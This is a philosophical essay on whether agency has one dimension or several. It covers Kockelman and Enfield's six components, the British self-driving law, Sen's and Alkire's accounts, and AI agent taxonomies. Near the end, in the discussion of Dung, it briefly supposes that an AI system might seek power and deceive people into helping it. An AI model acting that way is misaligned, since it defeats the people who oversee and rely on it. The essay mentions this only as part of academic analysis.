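# Is agency one thing or several? Flexibility, accountability and the dispute over a single scale

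## What it means to ask whether agency has one dimension

Agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers, psychologists, anthropologists and lawyers use the word to distinguish those who do things from those to whom things merely happen. People also speak of agency as an amount, saying that an adult has more of it than a toddler, a dog more than a snail, and a freelancer more than a conscript. These comparisons presuppose a single scale that covers all these agents, and scholars disagree about whether one exists.

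Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* (2025), a critique of how AI researchers use the word "agency", compares three people: one walking, one driving a car, and one behind the wheel of a self-driving car that an outside company designed and built. Which of them has the most agency? The walker decides where to go, controls her own movements and is responsible if she barges into someone. The same is true of the driver, who can also go faster and farther. But the driver needs a licence, has to keep to the road, and can be prosecuted for lapses that a walker would only have to apologise for. One could say that she has more agency than the walker because she can do more, or less because other people restrict and police more of what she does. The third person is even harder to rank. She chose the destination, but software steers and brakes, and if the car hits a cyclist it is far from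 obvious who should be held responsible.

British law gives an unusually explicit answer. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is someone who sits in an authorised vehicle while its self-driving feature is on, in a position to control the vehicle but not controlling it. She commits no offence through the way the car drives. An authorised company is responsible for that, and the Act's official notes explain that regulators may sanction the company if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction. The user-in-charge must still see to the insurance, the children's seat belts and the road tolls, and she must stay awake, in the driving seat and off her phone. Her immunity generally ends if the car issues a demand that she take over and the time for doing so runs out. For all other purposes she remains "the driver", but nobody may treat a movement of the car as her doing unless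 she caused it.

These sections did not take effect when the Act passed in May 2024. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still expected further consultations and draft regulations in September 2026, with wider deployment from 2027. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), by the law firm Anthony Gold, examines a service already running in London that falls between human driving and self-driving. Since 3 September 2026, Uber and the AI company Wayve have offered taxi rides in which the passenger chooses the destination, software drives, and a licensed safety driver sits at the wheel ready to intervene. A 2018 statute makes the insurer liable without proof of negligence, but only if the car was driving itself, with nobody controlling it or needing to monitor it. The firm doubts that a taxi with a safety driver meets that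 test.

So the question of who has more agency becomes at least three questions: who controls the car's movements, who planned the trip, and who answers for a crash. All three have the same answer for the walker but different answers for the robotaxi, and lawyers have not yet agreed on who answers for its crashes. This alone does not refute the idea of a single scale. Its defenders can treat control, planning and answerability as inputs to one total, or reply that answerability is a matter for courts and insurers and was never part of agency.

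### Agents, actions and agency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), the philosopher Luca Ferrero instead uses "agency" for the capacity itself, which people keep while they are unconscious. His usage better suits a question about how much agency someone has, since a surgeon does not have less agency than her colleagues merely because she is asleep.

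Neither definition helps much until one knows what counts as acting. In the loosest sense, anything that brings about a change acts, as when the sun burns skin or vinegar curdles milk. Ferrero, who gives both examples, finds this too broad and starts from the contrast between doings and mere happenings. Being knocked over by a gust of wind is something that happens to a person, but getting up again is something she does, because it has a purpose and she will adjust her movements if something gets in the way. In the narrower sense most common in philosophy, an action is something that a being does intentionally, or something that follows from what it does intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a person who turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar without meaning to. Alerting the burglar is still her action, because she meant to turn on the light.

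"Agent" can also name a kind of being or a role in a particular event. When a spasm jerks a man's arm, he is still an agent in the sense of a being that can act, but he is not the agent of that movement. Similarly, the person behind the wheel of the self-driving car still has all her skill as a driver but isn't using it to steer. "How much agency does she have?" may therefore be a question about her capacity to act or about her part in this journey, and the answers differ.

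Playing that part doesn't require constant effort, either. On Ferrero's account, a sailor who lets the wind carry her boat is exercising agency as long as she monitors events and stands ready to correct the course. The safety driver in the London taxi does this, but the user-in-charge under the British Act does less, because she doesn't have to watch the road.

### The sense of agency

Psychologists and neuroscientists often study the sense of agency, which Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, defines as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the outside world. He distinguishes this experience from the facts of agency, meaning who did what, and from people's judgements about those facts. In his terms, a court's verdict is a third-person judgement of agency, and it may contradict what the defendant reports having felt.

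People's experience of control can differ from the facts in either direction. Some patients with damage to the middle of the frontal lobes have an "anarchic hand", which moves towards nearby objects while they experience the movement as involuntary. More rarely, some people with psychosis feel that they control events they have no influence over.

The comparator model is a standard explanation of why people feel that their movements are their own. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, a copy goes to an internal model that predicts how the limb will move. The brain then compares this prediction with signals from the senses. If the two match, the person feels that the movement was her own. Haggard notes that a perfect match leaves no difference to signal, so it is unclear how it could produce a positive experience of agency.

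It is odd to ask people who have just pressed a key whether they did it, so researchers also measure the experience of agency indirectly. In one experiment, a keypress caused a tone 250 milliseconds later, and participants used a rotating clock hand to report when each event happened. They placed the keypress slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than in control trials where each event occurred alone. This shortening of the perceived interval disappeared when the movement was passive, so it serves as a proxy for the feeling of having caused the tone.

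Haggard firmly holds that the sense of agency comes in degrees. A person may feel more or less in control of a machine, a horse or her own life. We can't infer anything about her capacity to act from this, because the feeling can change while the capacity stays the same. British lawmakers were concerned about a related error when they restricted the marketing of automated cars. A driver who wrongly believes that her car can drive itself may stop paying attention, even though she is still responsible for the driving.

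### Four views

On the single-scale view, all agents have a place on one line from less agency to more. The walker, the driver and the user-in-charge would each have some amount of agency, and we would only have to measure how much. Timaite and Castelle find this view in a 2023 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues on algorithmic systems with "increasing" agency.

On the threshold view, something either meets the conditions for being an agent or does not. Philosophers disagree about how demanding those conditions are. The standard conception, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, requires the capacity to act intentionally. In 2009, Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a "minimal agency" that even bacteria have, because they regulate their exchange with their surroundings to stay in existence.

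On the multi-component view, agency has several separable components, each of which may come in degrees. Enfield (2017), in *Distributed Agency*, which he edited with the anthropologist Paul Kockelman, lists intentionality, causality, flexibility (roughly, what one can do and foresee) and accountability (roughly, how others judge, permit and require what one does). Someone who holds this view would describe the three people in the car cases one component at a time, and might decline to rank them.

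On the attribution view, agency is a status that people give to one another and to things. Timaite and Castelle hold that it emerges from social interactions and can change with the observer and the legal setting. A researcher who takes this view would study who treats the driver, the car or the company as the one that acted, and under what conditions.

These views are partly compatible. A philosopher can set a minimum for being an agent and rank everything above it on a scale. People who hold the attribution view often also claim that agency is not a quantity, but one can accept either without the other. The anthropologist Laura Ahearn, whom Timaite and Castelle quote with approval, denied in 2001 that agency is a measurable quantity. But Vorhölter (2024) reports in *Agency* that she also defined it as "the socio-culturally mediated capacity to act", and a capacity is ordinarily something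 that people have.

### Degrees and dimensions

If agency comes in degrees, one agent can have more of it than another. The claim that agency has a single dimension is much stronger, because it requires that, of any two agents, either one has more agency than the other or both have the same amount. The comparisons must also be consistent, so that if A has more agency than B, and B has more than C, then A has more than C.

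Body size shows that a trait can come in degrees without having a single scale. If Ana is taller and Ben is heavier, neither is the bigger of the two until someone decides how many centimetres make up for a kilogram. Similarly, if agency had *n* components, a list of levels (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) would describe each agent. One agent would outrank another if she stood at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. This ranking is a partial order, which leaves unranked every pair in which each agent is higher on some component. A single scale needs a further rule that turns each list into one number, and different rules can produce different rankings. Agents with levels (3, 1) and (1, 2) total 4 and 3 if both components count equally, but 6 and 7 if the second counts three times as much as the first.

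A component can also lack degrees. Under British law, for example, a person either is or is not the user-in-charge of a vehicle at any given moment. The sense of agency, by contrast, has both degrees and more than one dimension. Haggard reports that it grows with the correlation between action and outcome, and he treats the complexity of the goal as a further dimension. For example, someone who clicks a button on a travel website controls a finger movement and also, indirectly, a trip abroad.

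Ferrero raises a more basic problem than the choice of weights. More complex kinds of agency may consist of the simpler kinds with something added, or the new capacities may transform the old ones. A human who chases someone is expected to be able to justify it, which a dog cannot do. If the ability to give reasons changes what chasing is for a human, the two may not share a component of agency that one simply has more of, and even comparing them on that component alone becomes doubtful.

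### Separable and correlated

In an article, Kockelman divided agency into elements, which Enfield (2007) called "logically separable" in a commentary. Enfield added that the analysis now invited ethnographic evidence on how different cultures distribute these elements. That is a separate task, because elements that can vary independently in principle may still rise and fall together in practice.

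His analogy comes from grammar. In an ordinary English sentence, the same noun phrase comes before the verb, determines the verb's agreement, and often names the doer. A linguist who knew only English might take "subject" to be a single thing. Linguists learned from languages of a different grammatical type that the properties of a subject can belong to different parts of the clause. Without those languages, the separation would have remained theoretical.

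For agency, the counterpart would be a society or an institution in which different people hold different elements. Vorhölter describes political meetings in Samoa where members expect people in certain positions to provide food or gifts, whatever their present circumstances or wishes. Members seldom speculate about why someone failed to do so, and duty depends little on individual intention. But the example concerns how people assign duties, and it doesn't show whether those with more duties also tend to have more control over what they do.

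A single number can be useful even where it is not strictly accurate, if the things it summarizes are correlated. Tall people tend to weigh more than short ones, so height is a fair guide to weight in a crowd. If control, planning and answerability were as closely correlated, a single scale of agency would lose little in practice. The British Act can support either side of this argument. The software controls the car while a company answers for the driving, which looks like a clean separation of control from answerability. For the user-in-charge, however, the two change together, because she gives up control of the driving and liability for it at the same moment and keeps her duties over things she can still see to, such as seat belts.

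The four views therefore disagree on three points. The first is whether, and how often, the components of agency vary independently in actual agents, since the mere possibility that they could is only a weak objection to a single scale. The second is whether accountability is a component of agency or a response by other people to agency that already exists. The third is whether, if agency has several components, any rule can combine them into one measure without an arbitrary choice of weights.

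## Flexibility and accountability: the account of Kockelman and Enfield

The most detailed version of the multi-component view comes from Paul Kockelman, a linguistic anthropologist, and N. J. Enfield, a linguist. Kockelman first asked how much a person can do with signs, and Enfield later extended his answer to behaviour in general.

Kockelman (2007) set out his theory in *Agency: The relation between meaning, power, and knowledge*, an article in *Current Anthropology*. The journal printed it with comments by other scholars. Enfield wrote one of the more favorable comments, and the anthropologist Robert Layton wrote one of the less favorable.

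### Signs, objects and interpretants

Kockelman takes his theory of meaning from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom meaning involves a sign, an object and an interpretant. When a cyclist in Britain holds out her right arm before turning right, the arm is the sign and the coming turn is the object it stands for. The interpretant is the effect on someone who takes the sign to stand for that object. If the driver behind her slows down, that reaction is the interpretant, even if he forms no thought about cyclists.

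Kockelman uses these three terms to define residential agency, the degree to which someone can control the expression of a sign, compose the relation between the sign and its object, and commit to an interpretant. The cyclist controls the expression of her signal if she can decide whether and when to put her arm out. She composes the relation between sign and object to the extent that she determines which gesture stands for which turn. She commits to an interpretant when she counts on a particular reaction, for example by moving towards the middle of the road, assuming the driver will slow down. Kockelman considers this kind of agency closest to what people ordinarily call "power" or "choice".

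Representational agency, his other kind, is closest to "knowledge" or "consciousness". It also has three parts: the degrees to which someone can thematize a process (make it a topic), characterize a feature of it, and reason with the result. Over dinner, the cyclist might bring up how people drive at that junction, complain that they pass too close, and conclude that she should take another route tomorrow.

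A person can have a lot of one kind of agency and little of the other. A road-safety officer who never learned to ride a bicycle may be able to explain arm signals at length, while a seven-year-old may signal perfectly but be unable to explain it. The officer has more representational agency in cycling and the child has more residential agency, so neither simply has more agency than the other.

### Degrees without a single line

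Kockelman describes agency as "multidimensional, graduated, and distributed". The word "graduated" matters for the dispute over a single scale. He defines every component of agency as a degree, so he can say that a cyclist with two good arms has more control over her signals than one with a sprained shoulder. He rejects only the assumption that all such comparisons belong on a single scale. His position is milder than that of Ahearn, who denied that agency is a measurable quantity at all.

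"Distributed" means that different people can hold different components of the agency behind one action. On a tandem, the front rider steers and chooses when to turn, and the rear rider may give the arm signals because the front rider needs both hands on the handlebars. Enfield, in *Human agency and the infrastructure for requests*, makes a similar point about asking for help, where the person who has the goal may not be the one who carries out the behaviour. Rossi and Zinken (2017), in *Social Agency and Grammar*, borrow the sociologist Erving Goffman's terms for this division of labour. The "animator" carries out the action, the "author" decides on it and the "principal" is responsible for its effects.

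The components can also be spread over time. Kockelman wants one theory to cover both the slow processes that sustain institutions and the brief interactions that those institutions make possible. Arm signals involve both. Officials and road users settled long ago which gesture means which turn, and the cyclist picks one in a second or so. She has nearly full control over whether she signals, but very little say in what the signal means.

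### The analogy with grammatical subject

Enfield (2007) praised the article above all for showing that agency is compound, a cluster of properties like the grammatical subject of a sentence. In languages with what linguists call ergative case marking, the properties of a subject can belong to different nouns. English uses "he" both for a boy who throws a rock ("he threw the rock") and for a boy who falls ("he fell"). Timaite and Castelle explain that speakers of an ergative language put one marker on the boy who throws and a different one on the boy who falls, and that the boy who falls shares his marker with the rock. Two tests for the subject of "the boy threw the rock" therefore give different answers in such a language. Asking who does something to something else identifies the boy, while asking which noun has the same marking as the only noun in "the boy fell" identifies the rock. In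 English both tests identify the boy, so English speakers have little reason to notice that there are two tests.

The analogy shows that a familiar word can cover several properties that look like one because they occur together in the cases we know. It does not by itself show that "agency" is such a word. For evidence of that, Enfield looked to ethnography, citing as a pointer a study by the anthropologist Eve Danziger. Duranti (2017) describes her work as based on a close account of how the Mopan Maya speak.

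The analogy is also limited because a noun either takes a given case marker or doesn't, whereas Kockelman's components come in degrees. Grammar can therefore support the claim that agency has several dimensions, but it has no bearing on whether anyone can measure the level of a component. The word "subject" also remained useful to people who write grammars of English after the discovery, and a single scale of agency might likewise be useful within one society even if it failed across societies.

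### How much control speakers have

Most of Enfield's comment is about how much and what type of agency people have when they talk. Kockelman had claimed that people control indexical signs less than symbolic ones. An index is a sign with a factual connection to its object, as when a cyclist's wobble is a sign that she is tired. A symbol works by convention, like a word or an arm signal. The cyclist plausibly has less control over her wobble than over her arm signal.

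Enfield accepts this but warns against concluding that language gives people unlimited freedom. They can often invent more freely in the hand gestures and diagrams that accompany speech than in the words themselves. Someone giving directions can trace a bend in the air however she likes, but she can't make "left" mean right. Word meanings vary little, because members of a community have to agree on them closely enough to understand one another. A speaker can coin a new word, but listeners will understand it only if she surrounds it with familiar words and constructions.

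This makes it harder to assign a speaker a level on any one component. In a whole utterance, she largely determines what to talk about, what to say about it and what to conclude, which are the three parts of representational agency. But she determines almost nothing about what a single word means. Her freedom to compose a message also depends on the size of the unit, so anyone describing her one component at a time has to choose the unit first.

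Enfield also cites an experiment that Russell Tomlin reported in 1997, in which speakers described a scene of one fish eating another. Enfield reports that by steering the speakers' visual attention, Tomlin could fully control whether they produced an active sentence, with the eater as its subject, or a passive one that began with the fish that got eaten. But the speakers presumably still knew how to produce the other sentence, and might have done so if someone had offered them money. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what determines a choice that speakers have no reason to think about than about what they are able to choose.

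Listeners constrain speakers too. Enfield borrows an example from Wittgenstein, who imagines someone asking for "the broomstick and the brush which is fitted on to it" when he wants the broom. The listener will wonder why he put it so oddly. Enfield concludes that speakers who want to avoid such puzzlement have far fewer options, because they have to stick to the normal way of saying things. In one sense that is too strong, since the odd request is still available and a speaker might even want it for a joke. But it will puzzle a listener who expects the normal wording, and a speaker is better placed if he can foresee this.

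Enfield calls all of these forces "agency-diminishing". In most of his examples, we can identify which component of agency is reduced, even though the term seems to return to a single scale. Shared word meanings and the normal ways of phrasing a request, for example, both restrict composition. The exception, which Enfield takes from Kockelman, is that people also restrain themselves by treating social rules as though they were external forces. A cyclist who stops at a red light on an empty street at midnight could easily ride on. None of her abilities has shrunk, so if she has less agency than a cyclist who ignores the light, it must be because having a duty reduces agency. But in his later work, Enfield lists having a duty as one of the components of agency.

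### The six parts

The later version keeps two headings from Kockelman's article, flexibility and accountability, and divides each into three parts. Enfield defined the parts of flexibility in 2013. The full list appears in the opening of Enfield and Kockelman's *Distributed Agency*, whose first chapter, "Elements of Agency", Enfield wrote alone. Timaite and Castelle restate all six parts, which the cyclist can illustrate.

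| Component | What it involves | The cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Determining whether a perceptible behaviour occurs | She can put her arm out or keep it in |
| Composition | Designing a behaviour so that it accomplishes something | She chooses the gesture that means a right turn and makes it early enough to help |
| Subprehension | Foreseeing how others will react | She expects the driver behind her to slow down |
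| Evaluation | Being open to praise, blame and demands for reasons | If she turns without signalling, the driver may shout at her and ask what she was thinking |
| Entitlement | Having a recognised right to do something | She may use the lane and turn at the junction |
| Obligation | Having a recognised duty to do something | She ought to signal before she turns |

The three parts of flexibility closely match those of Kockelman's residential agency, but each is a little different. Control now applies to any perceptible behaviour, whereas Kockelman wrote of expressing a sign. This is an improvement, because much of what people do, such as the cyclist's pedalling uphill, is not meant to communicate anything. However, "perceptible" still implies an observer, and it excludes purely mental acts such as adding up a bill in one's head, which many philosophers would regard as exercises of agency.

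Kockelman treated composition as linking a sign to an object, whereas Enfield treats it as designing behaviour to achieve a purpose. A cyclist who swerves round a pothole has composed her behaviour in Enfield's sense without making a sign stand for anything.

The third part has changed the most. In the ordinary sense of the word, to "commit" to an interpretant is to stake something on it, as the cyclist does when she moves out in front of a car. Subprehension only requires that she can foresee the reaction, which someone watching from a bus stop might do just as well, with nothing to lose if she is wrong. The idea of being bound by one's actions, which "commit" suggested, now belongs under accountability, if anywhere.

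The later list has no separate heading for representational agency but still depends on it. In Timaite and Castelle's restatement, all three parts of accountability involve giving reasons, which others can demand and a person may have the right or the duty to offer. A cyclist who tells an angry driver, "I didn't signal because I needed both brakes", has picked a topic, said something about it and drawn on the connection between the two. She could hardly give a reason without the abilities that Kockelman called representational. But on the later list, those abilities count only when someone is there to ask. A castaway who thinks carefully about her situation every day has no one to answer to, so her thinking would count for little.

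The largest difference is that both of Kockelman's triads concern what a person can do, whereas half of Enfield's list concerns how other people treat what she does. Timaite and Castelle understand accountability as answerability and hold that it cannot be located wholly within one individual. If accountability is part of agency, nobody could establish how much agency the cyclist has by examining her alone. Whether it is part of agency is one of the main points in dispute.

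It is also unclear how the six parts relate to causality and intentionality, which Enfield puts on the same level as flexibility and accountability in the book's synopsis. But Enfield and Kockelman titled the first part of the book "Agency as Flexible and Accountable Causality", which suggests that an agent shares causality with vinegar that curdles milk and is set apart by flexibility and accountability. Neither the title nor the list of six parts mentions intention. Presumably it comes in through composition, since designing a behaviour to accomplish something involves having an aim. A philosopher who thinks that acting intentionally is central to agency would probably want it stated more explicitly.

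### Changing one part at a time

The components are separable only if one can change while the others stay the same. We can test this by altering the cyclist's situation a little at a time.

Suppose she has injured her right shoulder and can't lift the arm. She has lost control of the usual signal, but she still knows which gesture she would make and can foresee what the driver will do if she doesn't make it. Composition and subprehension are therefore intact, and they help her find a substitute, such as calling out or getting off and walking the bicycle across. She also still has the right to turn at the junction. Evaluation, however, depends on whether the driver can see that she is injured. If he can see a sling, he will probably forgive her, but if a coat hides the injury, he will swear at her as he would at anyone else.

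Control can also fail when someone produces a sign without meaning to. Suppose a cramp throws the cyclist's arm out when she means to ride straight on. The driver sees her arm, takes it to mean a turn and slows down. There is a sign and an interpretant, but the driver can't know that she didn't signal on purpose.

Suppose the cyclist can use her arm again but is riding in an imaginary country where an outstretched right arm invites the driver behind to overtake. She still has control, because she can put her arm out whenever she likes. But composition fails, because the gesture no longer does what she designed it to do. Subprehension fails too, because she expects the driver to slow down and he speeds up. A guidebook might restore subprehension alone. If she reads in it that local drivers will misread the gesture, but not what local cyclists do instead, she can foresee the reaction but still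 has no signal that works.

It is much harder to describe someone who can compose a signal but has no idea how others will react to it. A signal is meant to produce a reaction, and one can't design it well without some notion of what that reaction will be. A cyclist can signal successfully by rote, without ever wondering why the signal works, because the people who drew up the signal code did most of the designing, and they had drivers' reactions in mind. Swerving round a pothole on an empty road, by contrast, involves nobody else's reaction. So whether composition and subprehension can be separated depends on the action. They are hardest to separate in communication, which is where Kockelman's theory began.

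The example of the foreign country also shows that flexibility depends partly on other people. When the cyclist crossed the border, her body and knowledge stayed the same, but she became less able to compose a signal because the people around her followed a different convention. Timaite and Castelle allow for this when they describe flexibility as a capacity that may be individual or distributed. Even the three parts of flexibility are therefore relative to a setting.

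Suppose a boy rides, signals and predicts what drivers will do as well as any adult, but is too young for strangers to blame. He forgets to signal, a car has to brake hard, and the driver shouts at the boy's father. The boy is as flexible as an adult, but the driver hardly evaluates him at all. At home, though, the father may scold him, because he had promised to signal at every turn. He has a duty and has to explain himself within the family, but not on the road. We therefore can't fully describe someone's level of evaluation or obligation without saying who is judging.

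The case also assumes, unrealistically, that the boy has an adult's foresight. Adults excuse children largely because they think children are bad at judging traffic, so in ordinary life low evaluation goes with low subprehension, or at least with the belief that it is low. Separating the two in this boy shows that the concepts are distinct, but it doesn't show how common such children are.

Rights and duties are easier to separate. A cyclist who has strayed onto a motorway has no right to be there, but she should still signal before changing lanes. An equally skilled cyclist, alone on her own land, has the right to turn and no duty to signal.

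A right can nevertheless affect what a person is able to do. In Timaite and Castelle's restatement, either the agent or other people can invoke an entitlement or an obligation. Suppose many drivers in a town believe that bicycles do not belong on main roads. Some of them will ignore a cyclist's outstretched arm, so the same gesture, made with the same skill, will accomplish less than it would elsewhere. The cyclist may insist that she has as much right to the road as they do, and if they come to accept this, her signals will start to work. A change in entitlement will then have changed her flexibility. The components remain distinct, since we can say which changed first and which changed as a result, but the example gives us reason not to assume that all six vary independently.

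### Layton's objection

Robert Layton found Kockelman's way of dividing up agency "unhelpful", though he expected opinions to vary. Kockelman had said in a footnote that he aimed to provide an analytic typology of important moves in the theory of agency. Layton replied that the value of such a typology depends on whether it brings out useful relations and differences between the ways people use signs.

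This is a fair standard, because a typology can be consistent and still be pointless. The standard also means that the cyclist cases can't fully answer the objection, since one can separate concepts on paper without learning anything about how people behave. Enfield called the article "a powerful demonstration" of the compound nature of agency, but conceded that some readers might find its presentation too compressed, and urged them to make the effort anyway.

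Layton's summary, however, gives a reason to keep at least some of the distinctions. He introduces residential agency as the degree to which one can control the expression of a sign, and mentions neither composing nor committing. If we considered only control, we couldn't describe what goes wrong for the cyclist abroad. She puts her arm out exactly when she wants to, but the gesture means something else to the driver.

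A better test is whether the scheme helps other researchers notice something they would otherwise have missed. Timaite and Castelle applied Enfield's six parts to six publications from 1993 to 1997 that define agents in robotics, software and AI, marking which parts each definition includes. All six definitions include control and composition. Only the one by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who researches systems of several interacting agents, also includes subprehension, which Timaite and Castelle also call anticipation. His is also the only definition with any element of accountability, namely the obligation of an agent that has benefited from another's actions to return the favour. They found neither evaluation nor entitlement in his definition.

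This is a modest success by Layton's standard. A researcher who asked only whether each definition made agents "more" or "less" agentic would have missed the gap shared by the other five, and one who treated accountability as indivisible would have missed that Castelfranchi includes only part of it. The exercise does less to support the theory behind the list. Timaite and Castelle already believed that accountability is fundamental to agency, so its absence from a definition is a defect only for readers who agree with them. They also recorded each component only as present or absent, which is enough to compare definitions but does not use Kockelman's claim that the components come in degrees.

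## Other lists of the components of agency

Enfield's list of six parts is one of many ways to divide agency. Sociologists, economists and AI researchers have made their own lists, some of which are older than Kockelman's article. Broad agreement among the lists would be some evidence that agency has parts and that Enfield identified the right ones. If every list were different, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that the choice of parts is arbitrary.

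### Lists made for people

In *What Is Agency?*, the sociologists Emirbayer and Mische (1998) divide agency into three elements by their orientation in time. The iterational element draws on habits from the past. The projective element is the capacity to imagine alternative futures, and the practical-evaluative element is the capacity to fit habits and plans to present circumstances. Suppose a woman takes over her father's bakery. She shapes the loaves as he taught her without thinking, hopes to open a café next door, and, when the flour doesn't arrive one morning, works out what she can bake with what is left.

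Emirbayer and Mische thought that earlier theorists tended to mistake one element of agency for the whole. Pierre Bourdieu and Anthony Giddens concentrated on routine, which explains why the baker gets up at three every morning but not why she wants a café. Rational choice theorists concentrated on the pursuit of goals, and theorists of public communication on deliberation. Emirbayer and Mische credit the sociologist Jeffrey Alexander with the first systematic attempt by a major theorist to divide agency into components. In 1988 he separated interpreting a situation from strategizing about it. They built on his division but objected that it left out time.

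Desmond's seminar notes, *Reading Interrogations #11. Structure & Agency*, quote Emirbayer and Mische's warning that any concrete action contains all three elements in varying degrees. When the baker improvises with the remaining flour, for example, she relies on habits she already has. So we can't use the list to find someone who has one element and entirely lacks another. It is better suited to tracking how the balance changes as a person moves between situations. Emirbayer and Mische wanted to use it this way, to chart how much inventiveness, reflection and room for manoeuvre people show under different constraints. The baker presumably relies more on habit in an ordinary week than in the week when she applies for a loan.

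The economist Amartya Sen needed a concept of agency because he thought that development should support poor people in shaping their own lives. As Alkire (2008), in *Concepts and Measures of Agency*, explains, he understood agency as a person's ability to act on behalf of what she values and has reason to value. Alkire finds five features in his account:

- People exercise agency in pursuit of goals, and they have many goals at once. The baker may have plenty of agency over her shop and very little over where her family lives.
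- Agency includes effective power as well as control. A person has control if she makes the choices and directs the procedure herself, whether or not she succeeds. She has effective power if things turn out as she would have chosen, and because she would have chosen it. If the council bans lorries from the high street because the shopkeepers would want that, the baker shares in effective power over the traffic without controlling it.
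- A person's goals need not serve her own well-being. If the baker takes unsold bread to a homeless shelter every night and wears herself out, she is still exercising agency.
- Anyone who wants to identify agency has to assess the person's goals, since it isn't enough that a goal happens to appeal to her.
- An agent who judges a state of affairs should take into account her own responsibility for bringing it about.

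Alkire sets responsibility aside. Sen illustrated it with Bernard Williams's story of Jim, who must either watch a bandit kill twenty people or kill one of them himself and save the rest. Onlookers can simply be glad if Jim goes ahead, but Jim has to take into account that he would be the killer. Alkire thinks that this concerns how Jim should assess the outcome and does not belong to agency "per se". She also finds murder an awkward example for a concept that covers only goals people have reason to value. She acknowledges that this restriction prevents researchers from using Sen's concept to analyse oppression, cruelty or theft. For example, a burglar who plans for months and gets everything he wants has not exercised agency in Sen's sense.

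Alkire calls agency "inescapably plural in both concept and measurement" because a measure of one feature can miss the others. Surveys often use assets such as land or literacy as a stand-in for agency. She imagines two people with the same land and tools. One longs to play the guitar in the city but stays because his parents are ageing, while the other wants to farm for the rest of her life. A survey of assets would rate their agency as equal, although only the second is doing the work she wants. Most of the more direct measures that Alkire reviewed record people's control over matters affecting their own well-being, but neglect effective power and commitments to others.

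Her list differs in kind from Enfield's, however, because only some of the five features are components that could vary in amount. The baker can have more or less control and more or less effective power. But whether a goal benefits her or someone else is a fact about the goal, and having one sort of goal rather than the other doesn't give her more agency.

In *Performance and Encoding of Agency in Historical-Natural Languages* (2001), Duranti distinguishes two dimensions of agency in language. Performance is what people do by speaking, and encoding is how their sentences represent who did what. At the most basic level of performance, merely speaking in front of others establishes the speaker as someone they must reckon with. A greeting acknowledges that the other person could affect us, so whom people greet indicates whom they see as able to affect them. In Samoa, visitors entering a house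 do not usually greet children, or even some unmarried adults, whereas white middle-class Americans tend to greet newborn babies. At a further level, particular utterances count as acts, such as promises or threats.

When speakers encode an event, they can choose whether to mention the agent. If the baker tells a customer that "the oven burned the bread", she leaves herself out of the sentence. The example shows why Duranti considers the two dimensions mutually constitutive, since the baker's way of encoding the event is also an act of avoiding blame.

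Performance and encoding are dimensions of how agency appears in language, so they don't compete directly with Enfield's six parts. Duranti's working definition of agency is closer to those parts. Under this definition, an agent has some control over its own behaviour, its actions affect other entities and sometimes itself, and its actions are open to evaluation. Duranti regards evaluation as essential and holds that agency would be a meaningless notion without a real or imagined audience. He also claims that doing things through language always entails accountability.

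### Lists made for machines

Most of the newer lists come from people who want to compare AI systems. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) examined seven definitions of AI agents that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024, and settled on four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the capacity to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it. Goal complexity depends on how long and branching a plan the system can carry out and how many subgoals it can balance. Generality is the range of tasks and settings in which the system works well. Each dimension runs from 0 to 5. They illustrate the scheme with AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), two chatbots and a Waymo self-driving car.

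| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A partial order, which needs no weights, settles three of the six comparisons between these profiles. Claude outranks AlphaGo and ChatGPT, and the car outranks AlphaGo. But neither the car nor Claude outranks the other, because the car is more autonomous and Claude is more general.

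Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use each dimension to answer a different regulatory question. A system's autonomy helps determine how closely people should supervise it, and its efficacy helps determine how strict the safety requirements should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check that the system is pursuing the goals people want it to. Generality affects whether rules for a single industry will be enough.

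The philosopher Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is the tendency to seek out certain states in many situations and to maintain them despite disturbances. Even bacteria have a minimal form of it. In a more demanding form, the system compares the expected value of different actions.
- Autonomy is the ability to function without intentional intervention by others. A system has more of it if it relies on learning and not on knowledge that its designers built in.
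- Efficacy is the ability to affect the world through goal-directed behaviour without anyone else's mediation. People with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, lack it, though they may score high on everything else.
- Planning is the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons. It is enough, on Dung's account, that the system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

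The last of these resembles what Kockelman called representational agency. It requires no audience, so the castaway would get full credit for it.

Dung uses the same partial order to decide when it is true to say, without qualification, that one system has more agency than another. If the order does not rank two systems, the speaker has to specify a dimension. The purpose of the account is partly ethical. Some philosophers think that agency could give a being moral status even without consciousness, and Dung's dimensions let them say which aspect of agency they mean. The dimensions also help to specify which AI systems could seek power in dangerous ways. This would be harder for a system that depends on people to start it and carry out its plans, although it might deceive them into helping.

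The same word can have different meanings in two lists. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 a level of 2 for both autonomy and efficacy. Dung holds that language models without additional tools lack both, because they act only when prompted and affect the world only through people who read their output. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count influence through a human reader as a modest kind of efficacy.

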